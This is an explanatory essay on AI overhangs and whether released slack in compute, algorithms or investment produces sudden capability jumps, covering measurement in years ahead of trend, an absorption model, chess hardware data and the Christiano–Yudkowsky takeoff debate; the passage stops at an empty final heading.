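# When an AI Overhang Produces a Sudden Jump in Capability

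## What an overhang is and how a jump is measured

An AI overhang is a stock of unused resources that would make AI systems considerably more capable if someone used it. The stock might consist of computer chips now doing other work, money that investors could spend on AI but have not, algorithms that researchers know but have not tried at scale, or data that no model has yet learned from. When the stock becomes usable, capability might jump in one step to a level that the past trend placed years in the future, or it might climb there quickly through all the levels in between. Forecasters have argued for years over which to expect, often using the same terms to mean different things.

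An older and narrower usage concerns hardware alone. *Hardware overhang*, by AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI may develop, applies the term to a situation in which enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems already exists by the time someone writes the software. *Computing Overhang*, an entry on the discussion forum LessWrong, emphasizes new algorithms that use existing hardware far more efficiently than the old ones did. In *Taboo "compute overhang"*, Stein-Perlman (2023) asked friends what the phrase meant. Their answers differed, but the most common was that sufficient hardware for human-level AI already exists. Stein-Perlman thought that reading useless because very little hardware would be enough with good enough algorithms, so the statement is probably true at almost any date and can't be used to predict anything.

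AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* more usefully defines the overhang as how much more capable the leading labs could make their systems at short notice if they wanted to and the rules allowed it. The size of the overhang is then the factor by which labs could scale up their training computation. The broad definition above also depends on what developers could do at short notice, but it covers money, algorithms and data as well.

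### Inputs, slack and release

Developers spend money on chips, electricity and staff. The chips perform computation, which researchers count in arithmetic operations. Algorithms determine how much capability a developer gets from each operation, and the system learns from data. Because better algorithms can substitute for more chips, forecasters often combine the two into a quantity called effective compute, which is physical computation multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. If a lab performs four times as many operations as before, with a training method that needs a third as many for the same result, its effective compute has grown twelvefold.

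According to *Measuring hardware overhang*, modern chess algorithms improve on older ones by as much as a hundredfold increase in computation would, or about ten years of hardware progress. A new program on an old machine can match the old program on a machine about ten years newer, so the old machine already had the capacity for that level of play before the new program existed.

Increasing one factor in effective compute often doesn't help, although multiplying the factors suggests that it always does. Suppose a bakery has ovens that can bake 1,000 loaves a day, flour for 600, and one baker who can shape 100. Shaping is the binding constraint, the input whose shortage currently limits output, so a second oven would add no bread. The unused part of each other input is its slack, which is 900 loaves a day for the ovens and 500 for the flour. If the owner installs a shaping machine, output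 rises overnight from 100 loaves to 600, at which point flour becomes the binding constraint. If the owner instead hires one more baker each month, output still reaches 600, but in five monthly steps of 100 loaves rather than one jump.

A release is the event or process that makes slack usable. The machine and the hiring are both releases of the same slack, but only one of them produces a sudden rise. In AI, a release might be a research insight, the repeal of a rule or a decision to invest much more. A release may or may not advance the frontier, meaning the most capable AI systems in existence at a given time, including any that aren't available to the public.

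### Counting in years

Whether a rise counts as sudden depends on what people had reason to expect. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), a study of technologies from bridges to chess programs, therefore defines a discontinuity as abrupt progress far above what one would have predicted from the past trend. Its size is the number of years the advance arrived ahead of that trend. A discontinuity of 10 to 100 years is moderate, and one of at least 100 years is large. The researchers also judged whether each discontinuity was "robust", meaning that the earlier data formed a clear enough trend to show that the new point departed from it. A "jump" is the same thing as a discontinuity, except that it can be less than ten years ahead of the trend.

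The calculation is simple for a metric that grows in a straight line. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* gives the example of a metric that had been rising by two units a year and stood at 600 five years ago. A new development takes it to 800. The rise of 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took five, so the advance came 95 years early.

Most measures of computation grow by multiplication, and for these the formula uses logarithms:

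years early = log(actual ÷ expected) ÷ log(annual growth factor)

The logarithm of the ratio of the actual score to the predicted score gives the size of the surprise, and dividing it by the logarithm of the annual growth factor converts it into years. If a metric triples every year and stood at 100 a year ago, the trend predicts 300 today. A new system that scores 2,700, nine times the prediction, is log 9 ÷ log 3 = 2 years early, because the trend would have needed two more triplings to reach that score. The result depends on the assumed growth rate, and if the analyst had assumed that the metric only doubles each year, the same ninefold difference would be a little over three years.

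The same formula shows what a ten-year jump would demand. On a metric that triples yearly, a result would have to exceed expectation by 3 multiplied by itself ten times, which is 59,049. Slower trends are far easier to beat:

| Past trend | Factor above expectation for half a year early | For ten years early | For a hundred years early |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles every 104 years (book production in Western Europe before printing) | 1.003 | 1.07 | 1.9 |
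| Doubles every 10 years | 1.04 | 2 | 1,024 |
| Triples every year | 1.7 | 59,049 | about 5 × 10^47 |

AI Impacts' size classes suit the long history of technology, where trends moved slowly, but they are a poor way to detect important jumps in AI. In the Middle Ages, a seven percent surplus of books would have passed the threshold of ten years' progress at the previous rate. A fast-growing AI metric would need an almost unprecedented advance to pass it, and AlexNet, the neural network that won a well-known image-recognition contest in 2012, did not do so on error rate. A jump of only a few months' progress may still be consequential. In a field that triples its capability on some measure every year, a system that arrives six months early is 1.7 times better than expected, and one that arrives a year early is three times better.

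### A jump, a change of rate and catch-up

When capability is plotted against time on a scale that makes steady progress a straight line, a jump appears as a break in the line, which resumes at once from a higher level and may then run parallel to its old course. In a change of rate, the line continues without a break but climbs more steeply from then on. Western European book production did roughly this after the invention of printing, when its doubling time fell from 104 years to 43. In catch-up, the line is flat or nearly flat while slack accumulates. It then climbs steeply, passing through every intermediate level, until it meets the course it would have followed without the delay, and returns to its old slope.

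A lab may not catch up after a delay. *Cruxes for overhang* compares two simple models. In one, a lab that stops and restarts returns to the underlying curve as if it had never stopped. In the other, it resumes at its old rate from where it stopped, so it stays permanently behind the curve by the length of the stop. AI Impacts expects the truth to lie somewhere between the two.

Real data can also mix the shapes. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), from the research organization Epoch AI, compared candidate curves on four metrics. The curve that predicted three of them best consisted of two separate straight lines, which allowed a step in level and a new slope at the same moment. One of those metrics was the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into a single scale of model capability. Steady progress on a scale like this adds points instead of multiplying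 them, so the straight-line version of the years-early calculation applies.

The essay *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* also counts a sudden change in the rate of progress as discontinuous, and uses "continuous, but fast" only for growth that follows a single accelerating curve. Jumps and changes of rate are better treated separately because they leave different amounts of time to respond.

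Two of AI Impacts' conventions affect whether borderline cases count as discontinuities. When a metric starts to grow faster, the researchers don't accept the new rate as a trend until its third data point, so the first two points can count as discontinuities even when only the growth rate has changed. They also subtract the years since the last advance from the years of progress in a jump. A metric that stands still for a century and then makes a century's progress in a day therefore scores zero, because it has only returned to its old trend.

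The second convention is awkward for overhangs, since people who lived through such a day would certainly call it sudden. The formula breaks down if we take the flat stretch as the trend instead. A flat line has an annual growth factor of 1, and the logarithm of 1 is zero, so any rise comes out as infinitely early. For progress that resumes after a stall, we therefore need both the years-early figure and the time the climb took.

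### Which metric, and over what span

The same event can be a jump on one metric and ordinary progress on another. For the cotton gin, AI Impacts lists four metrics: cotton ginned per worker per day, the cost of producing a dollar's worth of ginned cotton, worker injuries and the value of cotton. A new machine could greatly change one of these and barely affect the others. AI Impacts also excludes metrics that someone could construct just to show a jump, such as weekly deliveries of seltzer to one particular street.

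An AI model's economic value can jump even when its benchmark score stays on trend. Suppose a developer trains a language model with ten times the computation of its predecessor, and accuracy on a prediction test rises from 99% to 99.9%. Errors have fallen tenfold, and if earlier models followed the same rule, the result is exactly on trend. Now suppose a job takes 500 consecutive steps, any mistake ruins it, and mistakes are independent. The older model finishes the job less than 1% of the time, and the newer one about 61% of the time. A company that could not use the older model at all might give the newer one a whole department's work, because reliability has crossed a practical threshold.

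A metric can also miss real gains. Developers train language models in two main stages: pretraining on large amounts of text, then reinforcement learning, which rewards good performance on tasks. Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text, does not depend on the second stage. An advance in reinforcement learning could therefore make models much better at science or programming without changing pretraining loss. The capabilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure, according to Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*.

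Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* that no existing scale of capability has units known to be equal, so the size of a jump depends partly on how the analyst draws the axis. One of Lewis's examples uses the time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes, and Opus 4.6 had one of 719. Measured in minutes, the increase was larger than all the progress from the beginning of computing up to Opus 4.5. Measured in doublings, it was about 1.3, which is a good result but not a greater advance than all earlier progress combined.

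Measuring a jump in years removes part of this problem, because stretching the axis doesn't change the date on which a given trend curve would have reached a given level. But the analyst still has to choose the curve, and the axis will influence that choice by making some shapes look more natural. The steamship *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size, but only 11 or 13 years ahead of a hyperbolic trend, in which the growth rate itself rises over time.

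The time span of a chart affects how sudden a change looks as much as the vertical scale does. On a chart covering ten thousand years, the industrial revolution looks like a nearly vertical jump, while a chart of its individual decades would show a gradual rise. Sparse data can also make gradual progress look sudden. If a researcher knows only that a record was broken at some point between 2010 and 2015, AI Impacts' rule assigns all of the progress to 2015, so five years of small steps appear as one large step.

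AI companies' release schedules also distort measurements of progress. Lewis imagines a lab that has the next top model and can either release it alone in six months or release a hundred small upgrades leading up to it. The first choice would look like a slowdown on a chart of rankings and the second like an unprecedented burst, although the final model is the same. To guard against this, one version of Epoch AI's analysis draws a straight line from each record-setting model to the next and takes a value from the line for every day, so that frequent releases don't count as faster progress.

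A daily chart of AI progress could settle whether intermediate levels existed. It could not settle whether anyone had time to react to them. A feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research might never produce a jump in the strict sense, since each step would be only slightly faster than the last, yet AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* concedes that if the loop became fast enough, people would experience something much like one. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means roughly AI with the full range of human abilities.)

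### What suddenness costs

Suppose a government expects, based on the trend, that AI systems will reach some dangerous capability in eighteen months, and plans to have tests and rules ready by then. A jump equal to one year of progress leaves it six months. The jump also skips the slightly weaker systems that the testers would have practised on. If the pace of progress doubles instead, the government has nine months and still sees those weaker systems first.

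*Cruxes for overhang* adds that time is worth most to safety researchers shortly before very dangerous models arrive, because by then they have strong models to study and a clearer idea of what they are preparing for. An overhang that opens then would take away those months. A large jump could also shift power. AI Impacts lists a decisive strategic advantage, a lead too great for rivals to contest, as a possible consequence, and argues that it probably requires a large discontinuity. On a steady trend, rivals who are a few months behind stay a few months behind, but if only the leader jumps, the gap grows before they can respond.

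Fast catch-up falls between these cases, and how dangerous it is depends on how long it takes. If it takes a year, testers have a series of intermediate systems to examine and some chance to revise their plans. If it takes a week, they are unlikely to finish examining the first intermediate system before the last one is running.

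## Why unused capacity alone does not produce a jump

The oldest argument that an overhang would make AI progress sudden is about computer hardware. Several AI researchers had predicted human-level AI mainly from hardware trends. They expected processing power beyond the brain's to become cheap, and the software to follow within about two decades. *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (Shulman and Sandberg, 2010) considers what would happen if software remained the obstacle for much longer.

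Sandberg's summary of their talk, *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), compares two cases. If hardware is the bottleneck, researchers build the first human-level AI as soon as they can afford a machine big enough to run it. That machine takes up most of their budget, leaving little computing power for extra copies, so further growth has to wait for new chips. If software is the bottleneck, hardware keeps improving past the human-equivalent level while researchers work on the program. By the time they finish, they have far more computing power than one human-level AI needs, and can immediately run it faster, in bigger versions or in many copies. Sandberg concluded that an early arrival of human-level AI would be fairly gradual and a late one very sharp, and that it was hard to argue coherently for one that was both late and smooth.

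Sandberg thought some evidence supported the software case. Hardware capacity had grown a billionfold since 1970 and the number of people in computer science twentyfold, but machine intelligence had not improved as radically. Perhaps AI depended on rare insights and on experiments that researchers had to do one after another. In that case, 10,000 people working for one year probably couldn't match 1,000 people working for ten.

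Nick Bostrom makes a similar argument in *Superintelligence* (2014). According to *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to the book, he defines the speed at which an AI's intelligence grows as the effort going into improving it divided by the difficulty of improving it. The difficulty could be very low if researchers find one last key insight when everything else is ready. A project could then grow by orders of magnitude just by buying more hardware, and its AI could quickly learn from everything people have written.

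These arguments explain how a large stock of hardware could build up. The jump is sudden because they also assume that software goes from inadequate to adequate in one step. A commenter on the guide asked why a human-level AI that could read very fast would not already have read most of the internet while it was becoming human-level. The commenter also thought it would be odd for developers to have left cheap hardware idle, since hardware can partly substitute for good software. Another participant suggested that the ability to use these resources might itself jump, perhaps because weaker systems can't read at all, but conceded that something other than the unused resources would then have to explain that jump.

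In a 2019 forum discussion, one commenter argued that any AI that becomes very capable by exploiting a hardware overhang should be preceded by a slightly less capable one. This slightly earlier AI would have exploited the same hardware with somewhat worse algorithms or training data. (The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano has made a more general argument of this kind.) Someone replied that a conceptual breakthrough between the two programs could be what makes the hardware useful, so there might never be a program that used it moderately well.

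*Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities*, which describes a formal model of these debates, takes a view between the two positions. It includes a path by which abundant hardware carries the first human-level system far beyond human level. But it does not treat an overhang as sufficient for a discontinuity, because developers might use more and more of the available hardware as they approach human level. Something else has to cause a jump first, and the overhang then makes that jump much larger.

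### A model of absorption

Simple arithmetic shows how this works. Let H be the computing power that exists, and k the amount that the best available software can exploit. Then

usable compute = min(H, k)

which means whichever of the two is smaller. Suppose H is fixed and k starts at 1% of it, so that full use of the hardware would multiply usable compute by 100. If ordinary research triples k every year, developers are using 3% of the hardware after one year, 9% after two, 27% after three and 81% after four. They absorb the last of the slack after log 100 ÷ log 3, or about 4.2 years.

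Usable compute has tripled every year, so its growth is a straight line on a logarithmic scale, with no jump. The line would bend only when the unused capacity ran out, and it would bend downward, because there would be no idle hardware left for software to use.

Now suppose a single insight raises k above H at the start. Usable compute rises 100-fold at once, putting it 4.2 years ahead of a trend of tripling every year. A government that expected eighteen months' warning would get none, even though the jump is below AI Impacts' ten-year threshold.

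The size of the jump is limited by the smaller of two numbers: the factor by which the insight raises k and the factor by which H exceeds k. An insight that lets software exploit a thousand times more hardware yields only a 100-fold gain if there is 100 times more hardware to exploit. An overhang can therefore be called an amplifier. AI Impacts used similar language in 2018, when it wrote that a hardware overhang might amplify the impact of human-level AI. It has also applied the point to the ease of copying software. A new audio player can spread to millions of machines, but on each one it replaces a player that was only slightly worse, so AI Impacts expects copying to enlarge an existing discontinuity and doubts that it could create one.

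The model comes closer to the situation Shulman and Sandberg described if hardware grows too. If H doubles every year while k triples, software absorbs the slack in about 11.4 years. If H grows faster than k, the slack grows every year, and so does the jump that a big enough insight could cause. Delay therefore makes the eventual jump worse only while hardware is outpacing software's ability to use it, and only if the insight is big.

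Several smaller insights would release the same slack in smaller steps. *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* assumes for simplicity that the remaining breakthroughs are of similar size, so that each counts for less the more of them there are. With the hundredfold slack from the example, and a trend that triples yearly, the steps would be:

| Insights needed to absorb the slack | Gain from each | Years of progress in each |
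|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100-fold | 4.2 |
| 2 | 10-fold | 2.1 |
| 4 | 3.2-fold | 1.0 |
| 10 | 1.6-fold | 0.4 |

The number of insights still to come is very uncertain. *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* roughly counts three major paradigms in the history of AI so far, and perhaps ten times as many decent-sized breakthroughs. It treats up to two more paradigms and nine more breakthroughs as "few", a range that covers everything from no jump to a very large one. It also quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who listed four conceptual advances that AI still needed, including language understanding and the ability to build on earlier learning. Each of these may represent a series of smaller breakthroughs.

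Even a long series could end in a jump if the components are useless until the last one is in place. The paper calls this a case of "missing gears". Its example is whole brain emulation, the detailed simulation of a particular brain, where getting 99% of the way presumably gives far less than 99% of the capability. In the model, k would hardly change for years and then jump past H.

### The case for a single insight

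One reason to expect a sudden jump is that intelligence might be simple. If people can discover a very valuable technology in one or two steps, each step has to bring a lot of progress. AI Impacts gives some reasons to think intelligence is like this. Evolution found it relatively quickly, and the mental moves needed to play Go might be nearly all that a large class of intellectual work requires. Deep learning, the training of large neural networks, might even already be the algorithm for intelligence. But then the main task left is to accumulate hardware, and we would ordinarily expect that to bring continuous progress.

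AI Impacts found the argument from simplicity weak. People have invented many simple things, yet large discontinuities are rare, so simplicity does not seem to cause them often. We would need a strong reason to think that intelligence is far simpler than all those other inventions, and AI Impacts knew of none. The philosopher David Thorstad has a related objection. According to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of *Against the singularity hypothesis*, he thinks that suggesting we could be a single software insight away from an intelligence explosion only restates the hypothesis and gives no evidence for it.

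Discontinuities are rare, which is good evidence against leaps of ten or more years of progress. It is much weaker evidence against the hundredfold insight in the model, because that insight equals 4.2 years of progress, too little for AI Impacts to have counted it.

Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, gives the kind of specific reason that AI Impacts asked for. Byrnes believes there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that large language models lack, and that the human brain proves it exists. The cortex, the brain's outer layer, consists of about 100 million repeating units with roughly six layers each, and Byrnes regards it as more or less a single learning algorithm. The design has to be simple enough to fit in the genome, and little evolution separates humans from chimpanzees. Yet humans went on to invent farming, science and rockets without any change to that design.

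If researchers found this algorithm, existing hardware would far exceed what it needs. Byrnes guesses that a single gaming graphics card could train a human-level system from scratch, using a thousandth of the computation that went into language models in 2022. For comparison, GPT-4's training took about 2 × 10^25 operations. Byrnes also expects only perhaps 0 to 30 person-years of further research between the first version that does anything impressive and an AI that far surpasses humans in essentially every domain. That could take anywhere from almost no time to two years, and one training run might cross both thresholds in the same week.

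Byrnes gives examples to explain how such a valuable algorithm could remain undiscovered. Wheeled suitcases and Bitcoin could have appeared years before they did, though Byrnes concedes that overlooked breakthroughs of this kind are rare. The Riemann hypothesis, a famous mathematical conjecture, was still unproved when Byrnes wrote, despite a million-dollar prize. Byrnes expects language models to help in the search for a new paradigm only in the way that search engines and programming tools do. If they speed up the search considerably, other AI research will probably speed up too, and the new algorithm will stand out less from the trend when it arrives.

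Byrnes gives a good reason to doubt that weaker versions of the algorithm will smooth the transition. Progress will be slow only if something slows it down. A defender of gradual progress can argue that developers will already have made any particular easy improvement and that some other obstacle will set the pace, but this argument can't apply to every improvement. Byrnes sees no obstacle that would let the new kind of AI do impressive things and then keep it below superhuman level through hundreds of person-years of work.

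A commenter on the essay suggests that inefficiency could slow the new algorithm's progress. The first working version might need 1,000 times as much computation as the brain to match top human experts. If efficiency tripled each year, for example, closing that gap would take 6.3 years. The commenter adds that language models also have a core simple enough to explain in a 30-page guide, yet took many years of research to reach their present level. Developers could also combine an early version of the new algorithm with language models, so some of its gains would become part of the existing trend.

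On this view, plentiful hardware may make the transition more gradual, because someone with a large cluster can run an inefficient early version that would be useless on a small machine. The replier expects that more than a year before anyone can train a superhuman AI on a gaming card, someone will use a much bigger cluster to train a system that automates large parts of AI research. The min(H, k) model leaves this out because it treats hardware only as capacity that sits unused until software improves, when in practice more hardware also allows less efficient software to work.

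An estimate in the same reply partly supports Byrnes. It is based on the training record of AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go by playing against itself, and puts the computation needed to go from a skilled human's level to a strongly superhuman one at 30 to 300 times more. A hundredfold slack falls within that range, so a developer who reached the skilled-human level using 1% of the available hardware might cover most of the distance very quickly, provided the program could use the other 99%.

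The brain is stronger evidence that an efficient undiscovered algorithm exists than that it will arrive in one step. A one-step arrival also requires partial versions of the algorithm to be nearly useless. Byrnes observes that current simulations based on theories of the cortex are toys with no practical use. That would be expected if only a few components were missing, or if researchers were still far from understanding the cortex and had many separate discoveries to make.

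### Slack in computer chess

In chess, unlike in AI generally, researchers can measure the unused capacity after the fact by running a new program at the speed of an old machine. *Measuring hardware overhang* did this with Stockfish 8, a 2016 program, and estimated that it would have played at the level of Garry Kasparov, then world champion, on a 1994 desktop computer. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, by the same author, used better speed measurements and moved the date to 1997, the year IBM's Deep Blue beat Kasparov using a supercomputer with 480 special-purpose chess chips. Programs written for home computers did not reach Kasparov's level until about 2006.

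If someone had written Stockfish 8 in 1997, home-computer chess would have leapt about nine years ahead, but no such leap happened. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* examined the best program's rating at the end of each year from 1984 to 2018, on a Swedish Chess Computer Association list, and found no discontinuity of ten years or more. The largest departure from an otherwise regular trend was a four-year jump in 2008.

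It is unclear how much of that jump came from software. The association began testing on faster computers at the same time as a strong new program, Rybka 3, entered its list. The write-up of the Stockfish experiments describes the jump as an artifact of this list and says similar lists don't have it. But an earlier analysis by Katja Grace, which AI Impacts quotes, found large jumps around that time in two other lists that had not changed their hardware. If Grace is right, a good new program did produce a modest jump in chess.

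The rest of the slack seems to have disappeared gradually. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* compared versions of Stockfish from 2013 and 2021 and found that the older one needed about 32 times as much computation to match the newer one, an improvement of roughly 1.5 times a year. Good home processors became about eight times faster over the same period, and the author attributes 50–70% of the total gain in playing strength to better algorithms. The games were all very short, and comparing two versions can't show how large the individual steps between them were. Still, Stockfish's developers test code changes by playing large numbers of fast games, which suits many small improvements.

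Chess also shows that a jump in usable compute can be a much smaller jump in capability. The 2021 follow-up measured Stockfish 8's strength in Elo points, the standard chess rating, as its author repeatedly halved the number of positions it could examine per move:

| Positions examined per move | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| 4,300 | 1,903 |
| 68,300 | 2,802 |
| 1,092,300 | 3,205 |
| 17,476,400 | 3,302 |

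Each row has 16 times the computation of the one above. The first 16-fold increase adds 899 points, the next adds 403 and the last only 97. Another program, Houdini 3, gave a different curve, so the exact pattern depends on the software. But a developer who suddenly gained 16 times more computation would see a large improvement at the low end of this range and might barely notice one at the high end.

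Some of the hardware that seems available may also be unusable when the insight comes. Chess programs based on neural networks can outplay classical ones on modern machines, but they lose more of their strength on slow machines, especially those without graphics processors, and some old computers can't run the larger networks at all. *Measuring hardware overhang* concludes that if a future AI breakthrough depends on a new type of chip or on much more memory, older hardware does not count towards H, and the overhang stays small until factories have produced enough of the new machines.

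## The market argument that visible slack is used up gradually

The model of absorption assumed that software would use more of the available hardware every year. One reason to expect this is that unused resources that could earn money attract people who want to earn it. This market argument has five premises.

1. The slack is visible. People know that the resource exists and have a rough idea of what it would be worth.
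2. Many actors can use it, so no single firm decides when its release happens.
3. Partial use pays. A developer who uses a tenth of the slack gets something worth having.
4. Investment can be divided. Developers can buy a little more of the resource at a time.
5. Nothing prevents people from investing, such as a law, an agreement or a shortage of some other input.

If all five hold, someone will use each piece of slack as soon as doing so is worth the cost, and capability will rise through the intermediate levels.

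Suppose another thousand chips would cost $20 million a year to rent, and the better model they make possible would earn an extra $25 million a year. A firm that notices this rents the chips, and it keeps renting more until the next thousand would earn only $20 million. If a better algorithm then raises the earnings from each chip by a tenth, the firm rents somewhat more chips, but probably not a hundred times more. The number of chips in use rises suddenly only if there is a sudden change in what they cost to rent or how much they earn.

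Under the market argument, some slack can remain. A lab may be able to train a model ten times larger than its best one but decide against it because the model would not earn back its cost. *Cruxes for overhang* would still count that as an overhang. According to the argument, this kind of slack shrinks in steps as costs fall.

### A slightly worse version comes first

The best-known statement of this view is *Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018). Christiano argues that someone will build a slightly worse version of a world-changing AI first, because a slightly worse version of something is easier to work out how to build. That version would still be extremely valuable, with almost as large an effect on economic growth and military power.

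Christiano also argues that if a developer can raise enough money to train an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier it was almost certainly worth someone's while to raise half as much. That would have paid for an AI that could merely transform the world, and its owner would have made enormous profits for six months. The same reasoning applies to the earlier project, so a $16 billion project should follow an $8 billion one by six months, a $4 billion one by a year and a $1 billion one by two years. By the time the largest project starts, its predecessors have already used much of the slack.

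Christiano turned this into a prediction about the economy. World output now takes about 25 years to double. He expects it to double over a complete four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles.

AI Impacts applies similar reasoning to hardware, arguing that if more hardware brought outsized gains, developers would already be using extremely large amounts of it by the time they reached any given level of performance.

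The short evolutionary step from chimpanzees to humans, part of Byrnes's case for a simple core of intelligence, looks like a counterexample. Christiano replies that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for science or technology, so easy improvements in those abilities could go unmade for a long time. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a summary of the wider debate by the blogger Scott Alexander, compares this to a company that designs brilliant products but has never set up a sales department. When the chief executive creates one, sales go from almost nothing to millions of units overnight. But this can only happen at a company that has spent years ignoring profit. AI companies care about profit, so they will make a trivial change if it would make their product ten times better.

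The comparison works well for neglected opportunities but less well for undiscovered ones, because every chief executive already knows about sales departments. A company can care a great deal about profit and still not know which change would make its product ten times better.

### The value of a faster gun

Using up only part of the slack is not always worthwhile, and AI Impacts gives an example of what might happen in that case. Suppose guns become a hundred times more useful once their bullets travel faster than 500 metres per second, but extra speed is otherwise only slightly useful. Today's guns manage 100 metres per second. Manufacturers will try to build a gun that passes the threshold even if it costs nearly a hundred times as much to produce. When they succeed, the speed of guns jumps, but buyers get only slightly better value for money because the faster gun is also far more expensive.

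In an invented example, an ordinary gun costs $100 to make and is worth $110 to its buyer, so the fast gun is worth $11,000. The fast gun costs $40,000 to make at first, and that cost halves every year.

| Year | Cost of a fast gun | Speed of the best gun worth making | Value per dollar spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $40,000 | 100 m/s | $1.10 |
| 1 | $20,000 | 100 m/s | $1.10 |
| 2 | $10,000 | 500 m/s | $1.10 |
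| 3 | $5,000 | 500 m/s | $2.20 |
| 4 | $2,500 | 500 m/s | $4.40 |

Speed jumps fivefold in year 2. Value per dollar doesn't jump, but it starts to double every year. It rises this smoothly only if manufacturers know about the threshold in advance. Otherwise, it jumps when they discover the threshold, and each year of delay doubles the jump. If they discovered it only in year 6, when a fast gun would cost $625, value per dollar would go from $1.10 to $17.60 at once.

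AI Impacts describes the market argument as theoretical and does not know how well the evidence supports it. Its one historical example is nuclear weapons, which brought a sudden jump in explosive power per unit of mass but not obviously in cost-effectiveness.

The example also shows a limit of the market argument. People facing a new weapon care more about what it can do than about its value for money. The same is true of an AI system that could carry out a devastating cyberattack. If its weaker predecessors weren't worth building, the dangerous ability could arrive without warning even if no investor made an unusual profit. Christiano's version gives more protection because it includes the claim that the weaker predecessors will be worth building.

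### Secrets and small teams

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who expects a very fast transition to superhuman AI, attacked these arguments in an online debate with Christiano in September 2021. His main objection was that the market argument leaves no room for what the investor Peter Thiel calls secrets, which are important facts that could be discovered but that few or no people know. The argument implies that nobody will be able to spend $1 billion on computing for the crucial approach to AI before anyone else has spent $100 million on it. Yudkowsky thought that the history of technology was full of counterexamples, and that trillions of dollars might go into AI in general while the decisive prototype came from a neglected part of the field.

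Christiano replied that it usually takes a lot of work to get something valuable out of an idea, and that larger potential returns usually attract more people to do that work. The more people have searched an area, the less likely it is that one small idea will still produce a huge gain. He guessed that for any given important task there might be a single innovation worth as much as a tenfold increase in model size, but he expected such innovations to account for a minority of the progress.

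That concession is substantial, because on a trend that triples every year, a sudden tenfold gain equals 2.1 years of progress. Someone could accept Christiano's view of AI and still expect an occasional jump that would ruin a government's eighteen-month plan.

Rob Bensinger, another participant, objected that even a perfectly efficient market can't price in facts about physics or intelligence that no one has discovered. The AI researcher Rohin Shah answered that if discoveries with immediate, large effects have been very rare in other fields, there is probably a reason, and we should expect it to apply to AI until we learn otherwise. Shah agreed that details of the technology could overturn this expectation, but he didn't see any that did. The disagreement therefore depends largely on whether today's methods lead to human-level AI by gradual improvement or whether a different kind of algorithm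 is still missing, a question the market argument doesn't address.

Yudkowsky's favourite example of a small team was the Wright brothers, who built the first working aeroplane while the world was spending far more on other ways to travel. Christiano thought the example supported him. The first aeroplane was nearly useless, which was also why so few people had been working on it, and inventors had to make it much better before it mattered economically. As aircraft became valuable, a large industry grew up around them and progress became steadier. Nate Soares, another participant, suggested that on Christiano's view AI had its Wright brothers moment with AlexNet, and what remains is the long improvement from first flight to commercial aviation. Yudkowsky thought that moment was still to come.

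They also disagreed about Go. Christiano estimated that AlphaGo Zero was about 3,200 Elo points stronger than a 2012 program, when Go programs had been gaining around 200 points a year. At that rate, the improvement would have taken 16 years instead of five, so the program was 11 years early. He subtracted a couple of years for the faster hardware it used during play and noted that ratings from self-play run too high, but still settled on about ten years. By AI Impacts' standard, that is a moderate discontinuity, and it occurred in a recent and well-known AI problem.

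Christiano's explanation was that hardly anyone had been investing in Go. Individual programmers had set the earlier records, and then DeepMind, a large AI lab, put a team and far more computing power into the problem. A newcomer has much less room to increase resources this sharply in an industry that has already spent enormous sums. Go is an example of what happens when few actors are trying to use the slack, and it gives a rough idea of how much they can leave unused.

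### Markets that react late

Yudkowsky also objected that real investors are not as alert as the argument requires. During the debate, financial markets were falling because of troubles at Evergrande, a Chinese property company, that he had been reading about for weeks. Financial markets have far more participants than the AI industry and are much easier to enter, so if even they reacted late, he saw no reason to trust AI investors to react early. He made the same complaint about the Covid-19 pandemic, arguing that well-informed investors would have had factories for mRNA vaccines ready before it began.

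Christiano pointed out that the stock market had drifted down by 2.5% over the two weeks before its latest fall of 1.5%, so much of the decline had been gradual. Yudkowsky answered that he had meant the larger swings closer to Evergrande itself. A delay of a few weeks would also barely weaken the market argument. In the gun example, if investors were two months late, the jump would be only about 12%. The argument is seriously weakened only if investors overlook something for years.

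Yudkowsky also doubted that weaker AI systems would earn much. He expected regulation to keep self-driving cars off the roads and new medicines off the market long after the technology was ready. Weaker systems would then have little visible effect on the economy, and their developers would have less reason to expand them. Christiano answered that AI could bring large gains in chipmaking, data centres, factories and research, where it would need fewer permissions.

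Christiano named two situations in which he would expect something closer to Yudkowsky's picture. One was a sudden leap in investment, such as the world spending $1 trillion on AI research in a single year after spending $100 billion in all previous years combined. The other was people suddenly becoming willing or able to use AI to speed up AI research after a period when they were not. According to Astral Codex Ten, he put the chance of a fast takeoff at about one in three even without assuming either situation.

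The two men struggled to find a prediction they disagreed on, because both expected steady progress for some time. They eventually bet on the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for top school-age mathematicians, where Yudkowsky thought an early AI win was somewhat more likely than the other man did. AI systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached gold-medal scores in July 2025. The timing favours Yudkowsky, but a Google DeepMind system had reached a silver-medal score a year earlier, so a slightly worse version came first.

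### Training records and falling prices

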